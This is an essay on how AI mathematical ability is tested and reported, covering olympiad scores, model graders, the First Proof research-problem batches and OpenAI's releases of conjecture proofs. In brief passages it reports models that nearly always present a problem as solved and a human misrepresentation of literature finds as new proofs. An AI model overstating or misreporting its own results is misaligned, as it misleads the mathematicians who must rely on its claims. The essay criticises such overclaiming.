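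In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for a gold medal. Dawn reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, had confirmed the result. About a tenth of the human contestants won gold, and five had perfect scores. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said that it had worked under the students' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth.

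These results refute the claim that no model could reach that level, but they can't show how typical the two models were. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, several companies had quietly tested models on the problems, and a company with a poor result did not have to publish it.

Publicly available models were well behind. MathArena had each model write 32 proofs per problem and select its best one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points and GPT-5, which came out after the contest, scored 16, both below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

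According to Enterprise DNA, the next USAMO ended on 22 March 2026. MathArena tested models on it shortly afterwards. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released that month, scored 95.2%, or about 40 points out of 42. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. GPT-5.5 later scored 98.2%, but it came out in April, after the problems were public.

At the IMO in July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu solved all six problems. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes Xiaohongshu as saying that no language model had done this before under the IMO's official judging. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. Models could also reach a gold-level score cheaply. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that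 the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points in a test with blind grading, one more than the gold cutoff.

### What the March 2025 result supported

The March 2025 test was a sound measurement of the six models it covered. The models existed before the problems did, and the judges had a marking scheme before they started marking and didn't know whose proofs they were reading. I know of no later result that casts doubt on the scores.

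Even 24 failures in 24 attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average success rate of up to about 12%. The scores also depend on test conditions such as elicitation. One of MathArena's judges looked at the unselected proofs from the 2025 IMO and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without selection. In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI argued that models such as o3-mini already had much of the raw material for solving many USAMO problems, and that minor improvements could be enough. Its *We didn't learn much from the IMO* treats the later gold-level results as models realising that potential.

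The test gave much less support to the statement that models were "far from" olympiad-level proofs. That statement is partly a forecast, and we can't infer the rate of progress from six scores from one week. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, the three-person OpenAI team behind the gold-level model took on the project only a few months before the contest. The forecast also had no date or threshold, so Petrov and colleagues could fairly call the progress since then the substantial advances they had asked for, while Epoch AI could call it minor improvements. A prediction that no model would score above 50% on the 2026 USAMO would have been clearly wrong.

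One of the 2025 observations still held after scores improved. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test in which models are asked to prove false statements, made by altering results from recent research papers, and lose points if they claim a proof. GPT-5.4 scored 37.7% on this test in the same spring that it scored 95.2% on the USAMO.

### When models mark the proofs

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so testers would like models to mark the proofs. Petrov and colleagues tried this in 2025, giving the model graders the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows average points out of 42 for some of the proofs.

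| Author of the proofs | Human judges | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 12.0 |

If o3-mini had been the only judge, most models would have scored nearly half marks, and nobody would have published a claim that their reasoning was limited. o4-mini's scores were close to the human judges' scores for the proofs by Claude and DeepSeek, but far too high for those by the two OpenAI models.

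For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a jury. If their marks were close, the lowest one counted. Otherwise each model received all three assessments and marked the proof again, and the lowest new mark counted. As sole judges of their own proofs, Gemini would have given 85.7% and Claude 58.9%. The jury gave them 73.8% and 46.4%, within a point of the final scores after human review.

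Many proofs for the two geometry problems ran to pages of algebra, so the human reviewers assumed that the jury of three models had found every error in them. The reviewers would therefore have missed any error that all three models missed. This can't change the overall conclusion, because GPT-5.4 would still score about 62% with no points for either problem.

The organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a contest for university students, used a better arrangement in 2025 by giving their official jury a set of AI-written solutions without saying where the solutions came from.

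### Familiar problems, uneven years and flawed questions

New contest problems may still resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems, mostly easier ones. GPT-5 scored 95% on that AIME, or 28.5 problems on average. Even if it solved all eight from memory, it still solved 20.5 of the other 22, or 93%.

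Differences in difficulty are harder to deal with. A rise in USAMO scores from 2025 to 2026 could reflect better models, easier problems, or both. Running the 2026 models on the 2025 problems would keep the difficulty fixed, but the solutions are now public and could be in the models' training data. Easier problems probably can't explain a rise from 5% to 95%, but they could explain a rise of ten percentage points, since each of the six problems is worth about 17% of the total.

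Epoch AI has combined two sets of human difficulty ratings into one scale for the AIME, USAMO and IMO. When GPT-5 was among the leading models, public models solved more than 95% of problems rated 5 or below, and GPT-5 solved over 67% of those rated 6 to 7. A claim that models fail on problems with a given rating would be easier to retest in a later year than a claim that they fail on "the USAMO".

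Flawed questions become a bigger problem when testers look for failures. To build a harder test called Apex, MathArena searched the 2025 contests for problems that four leading models failed on every attempt. Late in the process it had 24 problems, but closer checking showed that half had flaws that made them unsolvable for the models, leaving 12.

The test software can also make a model fail problems it could solve. MathArena at first allowed 20 tool calls per problem on Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming problems, which was plenty for the models of September 2025. After a user complained, the group raised the limit to 200, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.

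## Unpublished research problems: the three First Proof batches

First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians started in early 2026, uses problems that a mathematician has solved but not yet published. Testing a claim that models cannot do research mathematics requires problems from research, because contest organisers write theirs for students who have a few hours and a standard set of techniques. Published research problems come with published solutions, and unsolved ones have no known answer to mark against.

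The project has run three batches of ten problems and changed its rules each time. All three cover only the last stage of research, when somebody has already found the right question and concepts and needs only the proof.

### Batch 1: encrypted answers and no official marks

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own work, most of them steps in larger projects. Each had a proof of about five pages or less. They first posted the answers in encrypted form, then made them readable on 13 February, about a week after publishing the questions. Encryption kept the answers secret during that week. It also committed the mathematicians to their answers, because anyone who had saved the encrypted file could later check that it hadn't changed.

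The questions were less secure, because the group had tried about 20 on Google's and OpenAI's models while choosing the ten. They switched off the option to share their chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

Abouzaid and colleagues did not call this batch a benchmark. They set no marking scheme and invited everyone to try the questions and share the results. Participants ran their own models, and nobody could check how much human help the models had received.

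OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) is unusually open about the repeated attempts and human help behind its results. The company ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted all ten proof attempts, including the failures. For some problems, however, staff chose the best of a few attempts. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and after hearing from experts they asked it to expand parts of some proofs. The model was also still being trained. It solved two problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued, so each new version was in effect another attempt.

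Choosing among attempts can greatly change a result. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five, and an expert who can recognise the correct proof will then report a success. OpenAI's experts couldn't always tell whether a proof was correct. The company initially thought its proof for Problem 2 was probably correct but withdrew it after the official commentary came out, which left five proofs it considered likely to be correct. OpenAI conceded that its process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

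The timing was also a small problem, because OpenAI posted its proofs at midnight Pacific time at the end of 13 February, and First Proof had released the answers that same day. If OpenAI had posted an encrypted copy of its proofs earlier in the week, nobody would need to compare times of day.

### Batch 2: the organisers run the test

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took over the testing and marking. They collected problems from mathematicians in many fields. Each problem had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September. Each also preregistered a statement of what was new in the argument, how the proof worked, and how hard the problem was.

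In late April the contributors screened their problems on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They used zero data retention, under which the company running a model keeps neither the question nor the reply. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final test. The organisers dropped two other candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and one because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Such screening is a good check for leakage, since a contributor may not know of every relevant paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a stronger OpenAI model, was not available with zero data retention, so nobody screened the problems on it.

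The organisers ran the tests between 28 May and 1 June. Every entry had to be a program that called models available to the public. First Proof started each program on a fresh rented computer, gave it all ten problems at once, and allowed it 24 hours with no further contact. The programs had internet access. Teams had to let First Proof publish their code, outputs and logs.

The four entries were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt and harnesses from three university groups. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the most successful harness, which came mainly from ETH Zurich. One model writes and revises a proof while a second looks for gaps. The program marks a proof as finished only if a fresh copy of the second model, which has not seen the earlier drafts, accepts it too.

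Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, then refereed the solutions much as they would for a journal. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names. This prevented favouritism between systems but not a general bias for or against AI, because the referees knew that all the solutions came from AI systems. At least two referees read each solution, and the editors gave it one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass.

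The boundary between minor and major revisions therefore decided whether a flawed proof passed. When referees asked about it, the organisers told them to treat an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the fix. Poor writing or missing citations could not lower a correct proof's rating below minor revisions.

Some of the errors show why specialists had to mark the proofs. For Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. Models can also make mistakes when checking proofs. ProofCouncil's critic accepted a faulty proof for Problem 8 and kept rejecting a proof for Problem 3 that the referees later passed. Abouzaid, quoted by Harvard FAS, considered the difficulty of checking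 the solutions one of the main findings.

### Results against the contributors' estimates

The referees had 39 solutions to mark, because ProofCouncil produced none for Problem 6. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The best verdict on Problems 8 and 10 was major revisions, and the editors rejected every solution to Problem 4.

Six of the preregistered statements give a rough idea of how much time the problem took, or would take, a person.

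| Problem | Human time, as stated in advance | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | A few hours | All four |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | Three |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | None |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | None |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | ProofCouncil only |
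| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness |

The time a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Two systems wrote essentially flawless proofs for the problem that had taken months, and none solved the one that had taken Guth about two weeks of part-time work. The contributors had already written down their estimates, so nobody could decide after the test that Problem 6 must have been easy. The contributors of Problem 8 gave a sufficiently advanced system a 40–50% chance of producing a clear and correct verification, but no system produced one.

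The problem statements left some marking decisions open. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p an inequality holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k and for some values of the form 2/k, and showed that it fails for most values above 1/3. ProofCouncil missed the contributors' main idea, a link to a well-known conjecture, but the referees found its results correct and new, and passed the solution. That decision seems reasonable, but the referees could only make it after reading the solution. The tester should state in advance how much of an answer to an open-ended question is enough.

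### Six problems or seven?

Published accounts differ on ProofCouncil's score. Castelvecchi's (2026) news report for Nature, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives six out of ten. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven". First Proof (2026) reported in its press release for the third batch that ProofCouncil had reached nine, two more than before, which implies an earlier score of seven.

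The editors' verdicts give six passes, on Problems 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The seventh is probably Problem 6, where repeated errors in OpenAI's service prevented ProofCouncil from submitting an answer. Its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved that problem when run alone, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as that model on every other problem. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed. No source explicitly states that the press release counted Problem 6, and Scientific American gives a different reason for its range: some answers were close to the boundary for a pass.

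The referees' work supports a score of six. A reader could leave out Problem 6 and report six of nine, as Schmitt and colleagues do, but should not count a solution that does not exist. The organisers could have avoided the ambiguity with a rule about technical failures. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 6 came from a separate retry. If one system may retry after a technical failure, the others should be able to as well, and the rules should set the number of retries.

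ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness each passed five problems, and the Princeton harness passed one. ProofCouncil passed more problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but it cost about $350 per problem, compared with about $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. Its unsuccessful attempt at Problem 4 cost $951.

### Batch 3: negative marks for wrong answers

The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for 24 hours each, and about 30 referees met on 8 and 9 October. The referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

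Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. A wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or openly partial one received zero, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists which systems could search the web.

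| System | Main model | Web search | Correct, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, run directly | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | No | 0 |

At least one system solved each problem correctly. ProofCouncil missed only a problem about geodesic boundaries, which GPT-6 Astra passed with a score of 0.67 but would have failed under a slightly stricter threshold. Prices had fallen since June. Running all ten problems cost $36 with GPT-6 Astra and $1,888 with ProofCouncil, compared with $117 and about $3,200 for their counterparts in Batch 2. Humanize cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every solution.

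First Proof introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A system should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%. With a 30% chance, it would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points by answering and zero by leaving a blank. This is useful for mathematicians, who have to read whatever the system produces. It also addresses a fault noticed by the judges of the 2025 USAMO, which is that models nearly always present a problem as solved.

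The counts in the table do not reflect the penalty, however, since a blank and a wrong proof both count as "not correct". Siege left five problems blank and was right on three of the five it attempted. A count out of ten makes it look much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which was right on seven, but the two were about equally reliable on the problems they answered. A blank is also weaker evidence that a model *cannot* solve a problem than a failed proof is. Siege may have found a promising approach to some of those five but left them blank because of the risk of a penalty. A tester who wants to know what a model can do should ask for its best attempt at every problem and its stated confidence, and apply the penalty separately.

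The systems are harder to compare because two of them had no web search. Those two came last, but they also used different models and software, so we can't tell from the scores how much searching helped. First Proof concluded that open-weight systems are far behind. A score of zero makes a large gap likely, but part of the gap could come from the missing search tool or the harness. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, which suggests that a harness can make a model perform worse.

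Some evidence suggests that search was not essential. Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness on the Batch 3 problems with GPT-6 Astra and no web access. It produced proofs for nine problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil solved. But a language model, rather than expert referees, accepted those proofs. The researchers also lifted the time limit for the two hardest problems, and the harness then solved one of them.

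### Choosing problems that models have already failed

Screening out problems that models can solve makes a test harder, but it also makes the score difficult to interpret. Suppose a group of models can solve 8 of 20 candidate problems, and the organisers choose 10 of the other 12. Those models would score zero on the test, although they can solve 40% of the candidates. MathArena's Apex set has the same drawback.

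The effect was milder in Batch 2 because the systems in the test had stronger models or far more time than those in the screening. It still means that ProofCouncil's 60% is probably lower than the share of research problems of this length it could solve.

The published record allows a rough estimate of how much higher the score could have been. The organisers reported dropping two problems during screening. If ProofCouncil had solved both, its score would have been 8 out of 12, or 67%. But some selection may have happened earlier, because First Proof had asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight, and contributors who knew what the test was for may have held back anything that looked routine. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, puts the number of questions at around 20, some of which went into a separate set for the public to try.

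The organisers should keep the screening, since it also removes problems whose answers are already in the literature, but publish the results for every candidate, including those left out. They could also drop only the problems that a model solved by finding an existing answer, and keep those that it solved by itself.

### Public models only

The rule requiring publicly available models had a good reason. Scientific American reported that in February the companies' internal systems did far better than their public ones, and outsiders couldn't see how. Public models also let other researchers repeat the test.

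The rule meant that some of the strongest systems did not take part. Castelvecchi names two excluded from Batch 2: Aletheia, Google's system for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI also had a stronger system than the one it entered. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that in May an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The same thing happened with Batch 3 in the autumn. On 6 October, the day after testing ended, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which presents a broad range of new results from an internal model.

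Batch 2 could therefore support a claim about publicly available models in late May 2026, but not about all models that existed then. It covered only some of the public models, because OpenAI was the only large company to enter. To test internal models under the same conditions, a group would need a company to run a fixed version inside its own systems while outside observers record every attempt.

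### When an unpublished problem resembles a published one

Problem 2 of the second batch had never appeared anywhere, but a closely related problem had. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a smooth paper Möbius band, a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist, must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this for almost 50 years.

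For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper, which bends but does not stretch, with a strip divided into triangles. Each triangle has one edge on the border of the strip, and the band has to shorten that edge and lengthen the other two. The task was to prove that √3 is again the limiting ratio. The published theorem does not apply to such bands, so a model could not simply quote it, but the ideas of its proof carry over.

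Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Some passages followed his paper line by line and used the same labels for the corners and sides of its figures. Two of the three solutions did not cite the paper. The fourth system applied the published theorem directly, as though it covered the new case, and the editors rejected its solution.

The answer had not leaked, but the source Schwartz built the problem from was public, which is one of the leakage routes that Angulo and colleagues list. The three successes still took more than recall, since the systems had to recognise that the paper was relevant and adapt its argument to a different setting, but they don't show that a model could have found the central idea. Schwartz had drawn this distinction in the preregistered statement, estimating that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve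 the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Without that statement, people could have presented the result as a breakthrough or dismissed it as copying.

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. Problem 10 is an exception, because its contributors described their argument as a von Neumann algebra counterpart of a published proof about groups. No system managed to adapt that proof. The systems also did well on some problems without following the known approach. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 used a different approach from the contributors' and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

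If contributors named the closest published result in advance and described what it lacked, as Schwartz did, testers could report separate scores for adapting a known proof and for finding a new idea. With ten problems per batch, each score would be based on only a few cases.

### Why the batches cannot be added together

ProofCouncil passed six problems in June and nine in October. The total of 15 out of 20, or 75%, does not describe any system or any test.

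| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| What counted as correct | No official rule | Minor revisions or better | Average score of at least 0.5 |
| Cost of a wrong answer | None | None | Negative marks |

*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the marking changed. A proof with a repairable gap might fail in June because the editors asked for "major revisions", but pass in October with an average of 0.5 because one referee gave it 1 and another gave it 0. The October rules could also be the stricter ones, since nobody has marked the same solutions under both. The name "ProofCouncil" also referred to different systems in the two batches, because the team had replaced its main model, GPT-5.5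 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra Pro.

Later work at UCLA shows how much scores depend on the marking. The university's harness passed five of the ten Batch 2 problems in June. Jiang and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, later reported that a new harness passed all ten. A language model judged nine of the proofs complete, and the researchers counted a partial result on Problem 3 as the tenth pass. They also let the search continue on two problems after the first run failed. They state that these results differ from expert validation. The new harness may well be better, but the gap between the two scores isn't a reliable measure of the improvement.

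As with the USAMO scores, the results from June and October may differ because the later problems were easier. The marking may also have been more generous, and with only ten problems, luck could account for a difference of two. First Proof could have distinguished between some of these explanations by also running GPT-5.5 Pro on the October problems. The older model could not have seen them in training, the same referees would have marked its proofs, and the run would have cost little more than $100 at the June price.

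### The June headlines and the October scores

Nature's headline on 12 June was "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test". Scientific American gave the systems a C–. A few days later, Gulf News published *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026). Four months later, First Proof headlined its press release with the news that frontier AI systems had solved up to nine of the ten problems.

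No human took either test, but First Proof accepted a problem only if its contributor had already solved it, so the human score was ten out of ten by construction. The contributors were specialists who each worked on their own problem, some for months, while each AI system had 24 hours for ten problems in ten fields. A real comparison would give the same problems to mathematicians who had not seen them, with a time limit and the same referees. Nobody has tested OpenAI's suggestion, made in February, that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the Batch 1 problems in a week.

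The June scores fairly measured four systems built on the public models of late May, but the headlines presented them as undated claims about "AI" and "humans". By October, a system that cost $36 to run had solved seven of ten new problems.

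## Open conjectures and the number of failed attempts

An open conjecture is a statement that somebody has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved or disproved. First Proof had to keep its contributors' solutions secret, but an open conjecture should have no solution to keep secret, so it seems ideal for a clean test.

A test that uses open conjectures can still go wrong if a solution is already in print without the tester knowing, or if whoever runs the model reports the conjectures it settled but not how many it failed to settle.

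### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists many of the problems Paul Erdős posed and records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. The model had instead found published papers that Bloom did not know about, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

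The website had listed these problems as open because its editor knew of no solution. Most lists of open problems are similarly limited by what their compilers know, since nobody has read everything. Finding a forgotten paper is useful to mathematicians, but it does not refute the claim that models cannot prove new theorems. Before the test, a tester can have a model search the literature for each problem, and can then drop any problem for which it finds a published solution.

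A problem with no published solution may still be close to being solved. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. The exceptions they give are three famous problems that many papers had addressed. OpenAI's models solved all three between May and August 2026.

### OpenAI's releases of August and October 2026

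On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Astra constructed a non-sofic group, which settled a 1999 question about whether finite shuffles can approximate every group of symmetries. It also disproved Connes's 1980 rigidity conjecture and settled three more Erdős problems. Each result came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

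OpenAI called these "a selection of ten results" and did not say how many problems Astra tried. The programmer Simon Willison noticed the omission the same day and also asked for the prompts. Ten results would be a success rate of 83% if Astra tried 12 problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000. Epoch AI accepts that nobody can count every attempt on a famous problem, since anyone can try one, but notes that the companies with the most impressive results have disclosed little about their own experiments.

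*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, September 2026) asks companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and to say how many others of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. For every result, it also asks for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. OpenAI had approached some of AGMAI's nine members, all prominent researchers, about an advisory board, but they formed an independent, unpaid group instead.

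OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October, met some of these requests. It contained 722 papers in 372 groups, and OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In one paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width before. The Lean statement of this theorem is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so it is unlikely to mean something other than what the paper claims.

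| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 10 | 372 groups |
| Problems tried | Not stated | About 4,000 |
| Complete Lean proofs | All 10 | 42% of groups |
| Prompts published | None | For 10 results |
| Stated computing cost | About $2,000 for all ten | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average |

The success rate calculated from the October count depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. Counting all 372 out of 4,000 gives a rate of 9.3%. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, gives 5.9%, and counting only results with a complete Lean proof gives 3.9%. The last figure is likely to rise, because OpenAI is adding Lean proofs as it obtains them. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn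 three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The results also depend on one another. The model's proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions (Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions) uses two other new results from the same release. An error in one paper could therefore invalidate several.

Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is correct, a judgment First Proof had to leave to expert referees. Lean can't show that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, so somebody who knows the field has to compare the two. According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the statements matched for the October proofs.

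Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the October results came from one agent with one prompt. By contrast, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing. But a result from a single prompt can still be the best of several runs, so readers need to know the number of runs per problem as well as the number of problems.

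### A 5% chance, tried ten times

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proving a particular conjecture on each attempt. In ten independent attempts, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and in fifty, about 92%. If the tester publishes only the successful run, readers may assume that the model can prove the conjecture reliably.

The calculation is the same for one attempt at each of ten conjectures, if each has a 5% chance. It doesn't hold when attempts on the same conjecture tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a model might always solve one conjecture in twenty and never solve the others. Its average success rate would still be 5%, but ten attempts at a randomly chosen conjecture would be no more likely to solve it than one.

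Adamczewski and Bloom's experiments contain both patterns. Before the test, Bloom chose 68 open conjectures for their difficulty and interest. Five models each got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. The researchers then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using various budgets and settings.

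| Erdős problem | Attempts that settled it |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 |

It would have been accurate to announce either five solved Erdős problems or a score of 3%, but readers would get very different impressions of the model depending on which one they saw. The computing for the five solutions also cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much as the original test.

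The $300 spending limit affected the score in one case. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this during the main test, but the attempt cost $405. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software undercounted the spending and let the attempt continue past the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score and reported it separately. This seems right, because the disproof is a real discovery whatever it cost, but the other models' scores come from attempts limited to $300.

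Failed attempts also raise the cost per solved conjecture. GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts in the main test cost $218 and $247, but the whole test cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved conjecture. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for the August proofs covers the tokens needed to solve those ten problems, and excludes any money spent on problems that Astra failed to solve.

A list of open problems also changes as models improve. Bloom chose from problems that were still open in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had solved some of the most famous ones. If testers keep replacing solved problems with unsolved ones, scores could stay near 3% for years while the models get much better. Keeping the original list avoids this, but a later model may have the published solutions in its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out any conjecture settled before a model's training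 cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

### OpenConjecture: 200 conjectures drawn at random

Whereas Bloom's list covers famous, difficult problems, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary ones. Its dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from mathematics preprints, mostly ones that have appeared since February 2026. A language model labels each conjecture as open or not. For the experiment, a stronger model rechecked the labels and removed another 337 conjectures, leaving 1,924. The researchers then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture at random from each, so that a few papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

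Three OpenAI models then worked on the conjectures in turn. Each could return a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved". Only unresolved conjectures went on to the next pass, along with the notes from earlier attempts.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
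| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, offering a resolution for 62.5% of the conjectures, up from 41% after the first pass. The ten-attempts formula does not apply here, because the later attempts used stronger models and started from the earlier notes. Seven of the 11 proofs in the third pass built on work from the first two passes. A typical attempt cost less than $2.

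Because the sample is random and the researchers report all 200 outcomes, nobody can suspect them of choosing conjectures that suited the models. The results should also hold, within a margin of error, for other conjectures in recent preprints, but they don't carry over to famous problems. Mathematicians sometimes publish a conjecture they have hardly tried to prove, so a model that settles one has not necessarily done something that mathematicians tried hard to do and couldn't.

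As in the Erdős episode, some of the answers were already in the literature. For nine of the proofs, a revised version of the source paper or a later preprint had settled the conjecture, although two rounds of checking by models had labelled it open. In three of these cases, the model also gave an argument of its own. In the first pass, the models could search the web, and they ran a median of 18 searches per conjecture. Some seemed to focus more on reviewing the literature than on working on the problem, so Jenne and colleagues turned off web access for the later passes.

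### Counterexamples that exploit loose wording

Many of the counterexamples were very simple. One conjecture in number theory failed for the trivial group, which has only one element, and another failed for a graph with a single vertex. Mathematicians often exclude such cases without saying so, or state the necessary condition elsewhere in the paper. The prompts told the models to interpret each conjecture as intended, but some models answered with a "literal counterexample" anyway. They often added a note that it refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, then suggested a corrected version.

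A model reviewer classified about 60% of the approved counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. The rest were standard constructions. But five of the six counterexamples from the third pass needed a less obvious modification of known examples.

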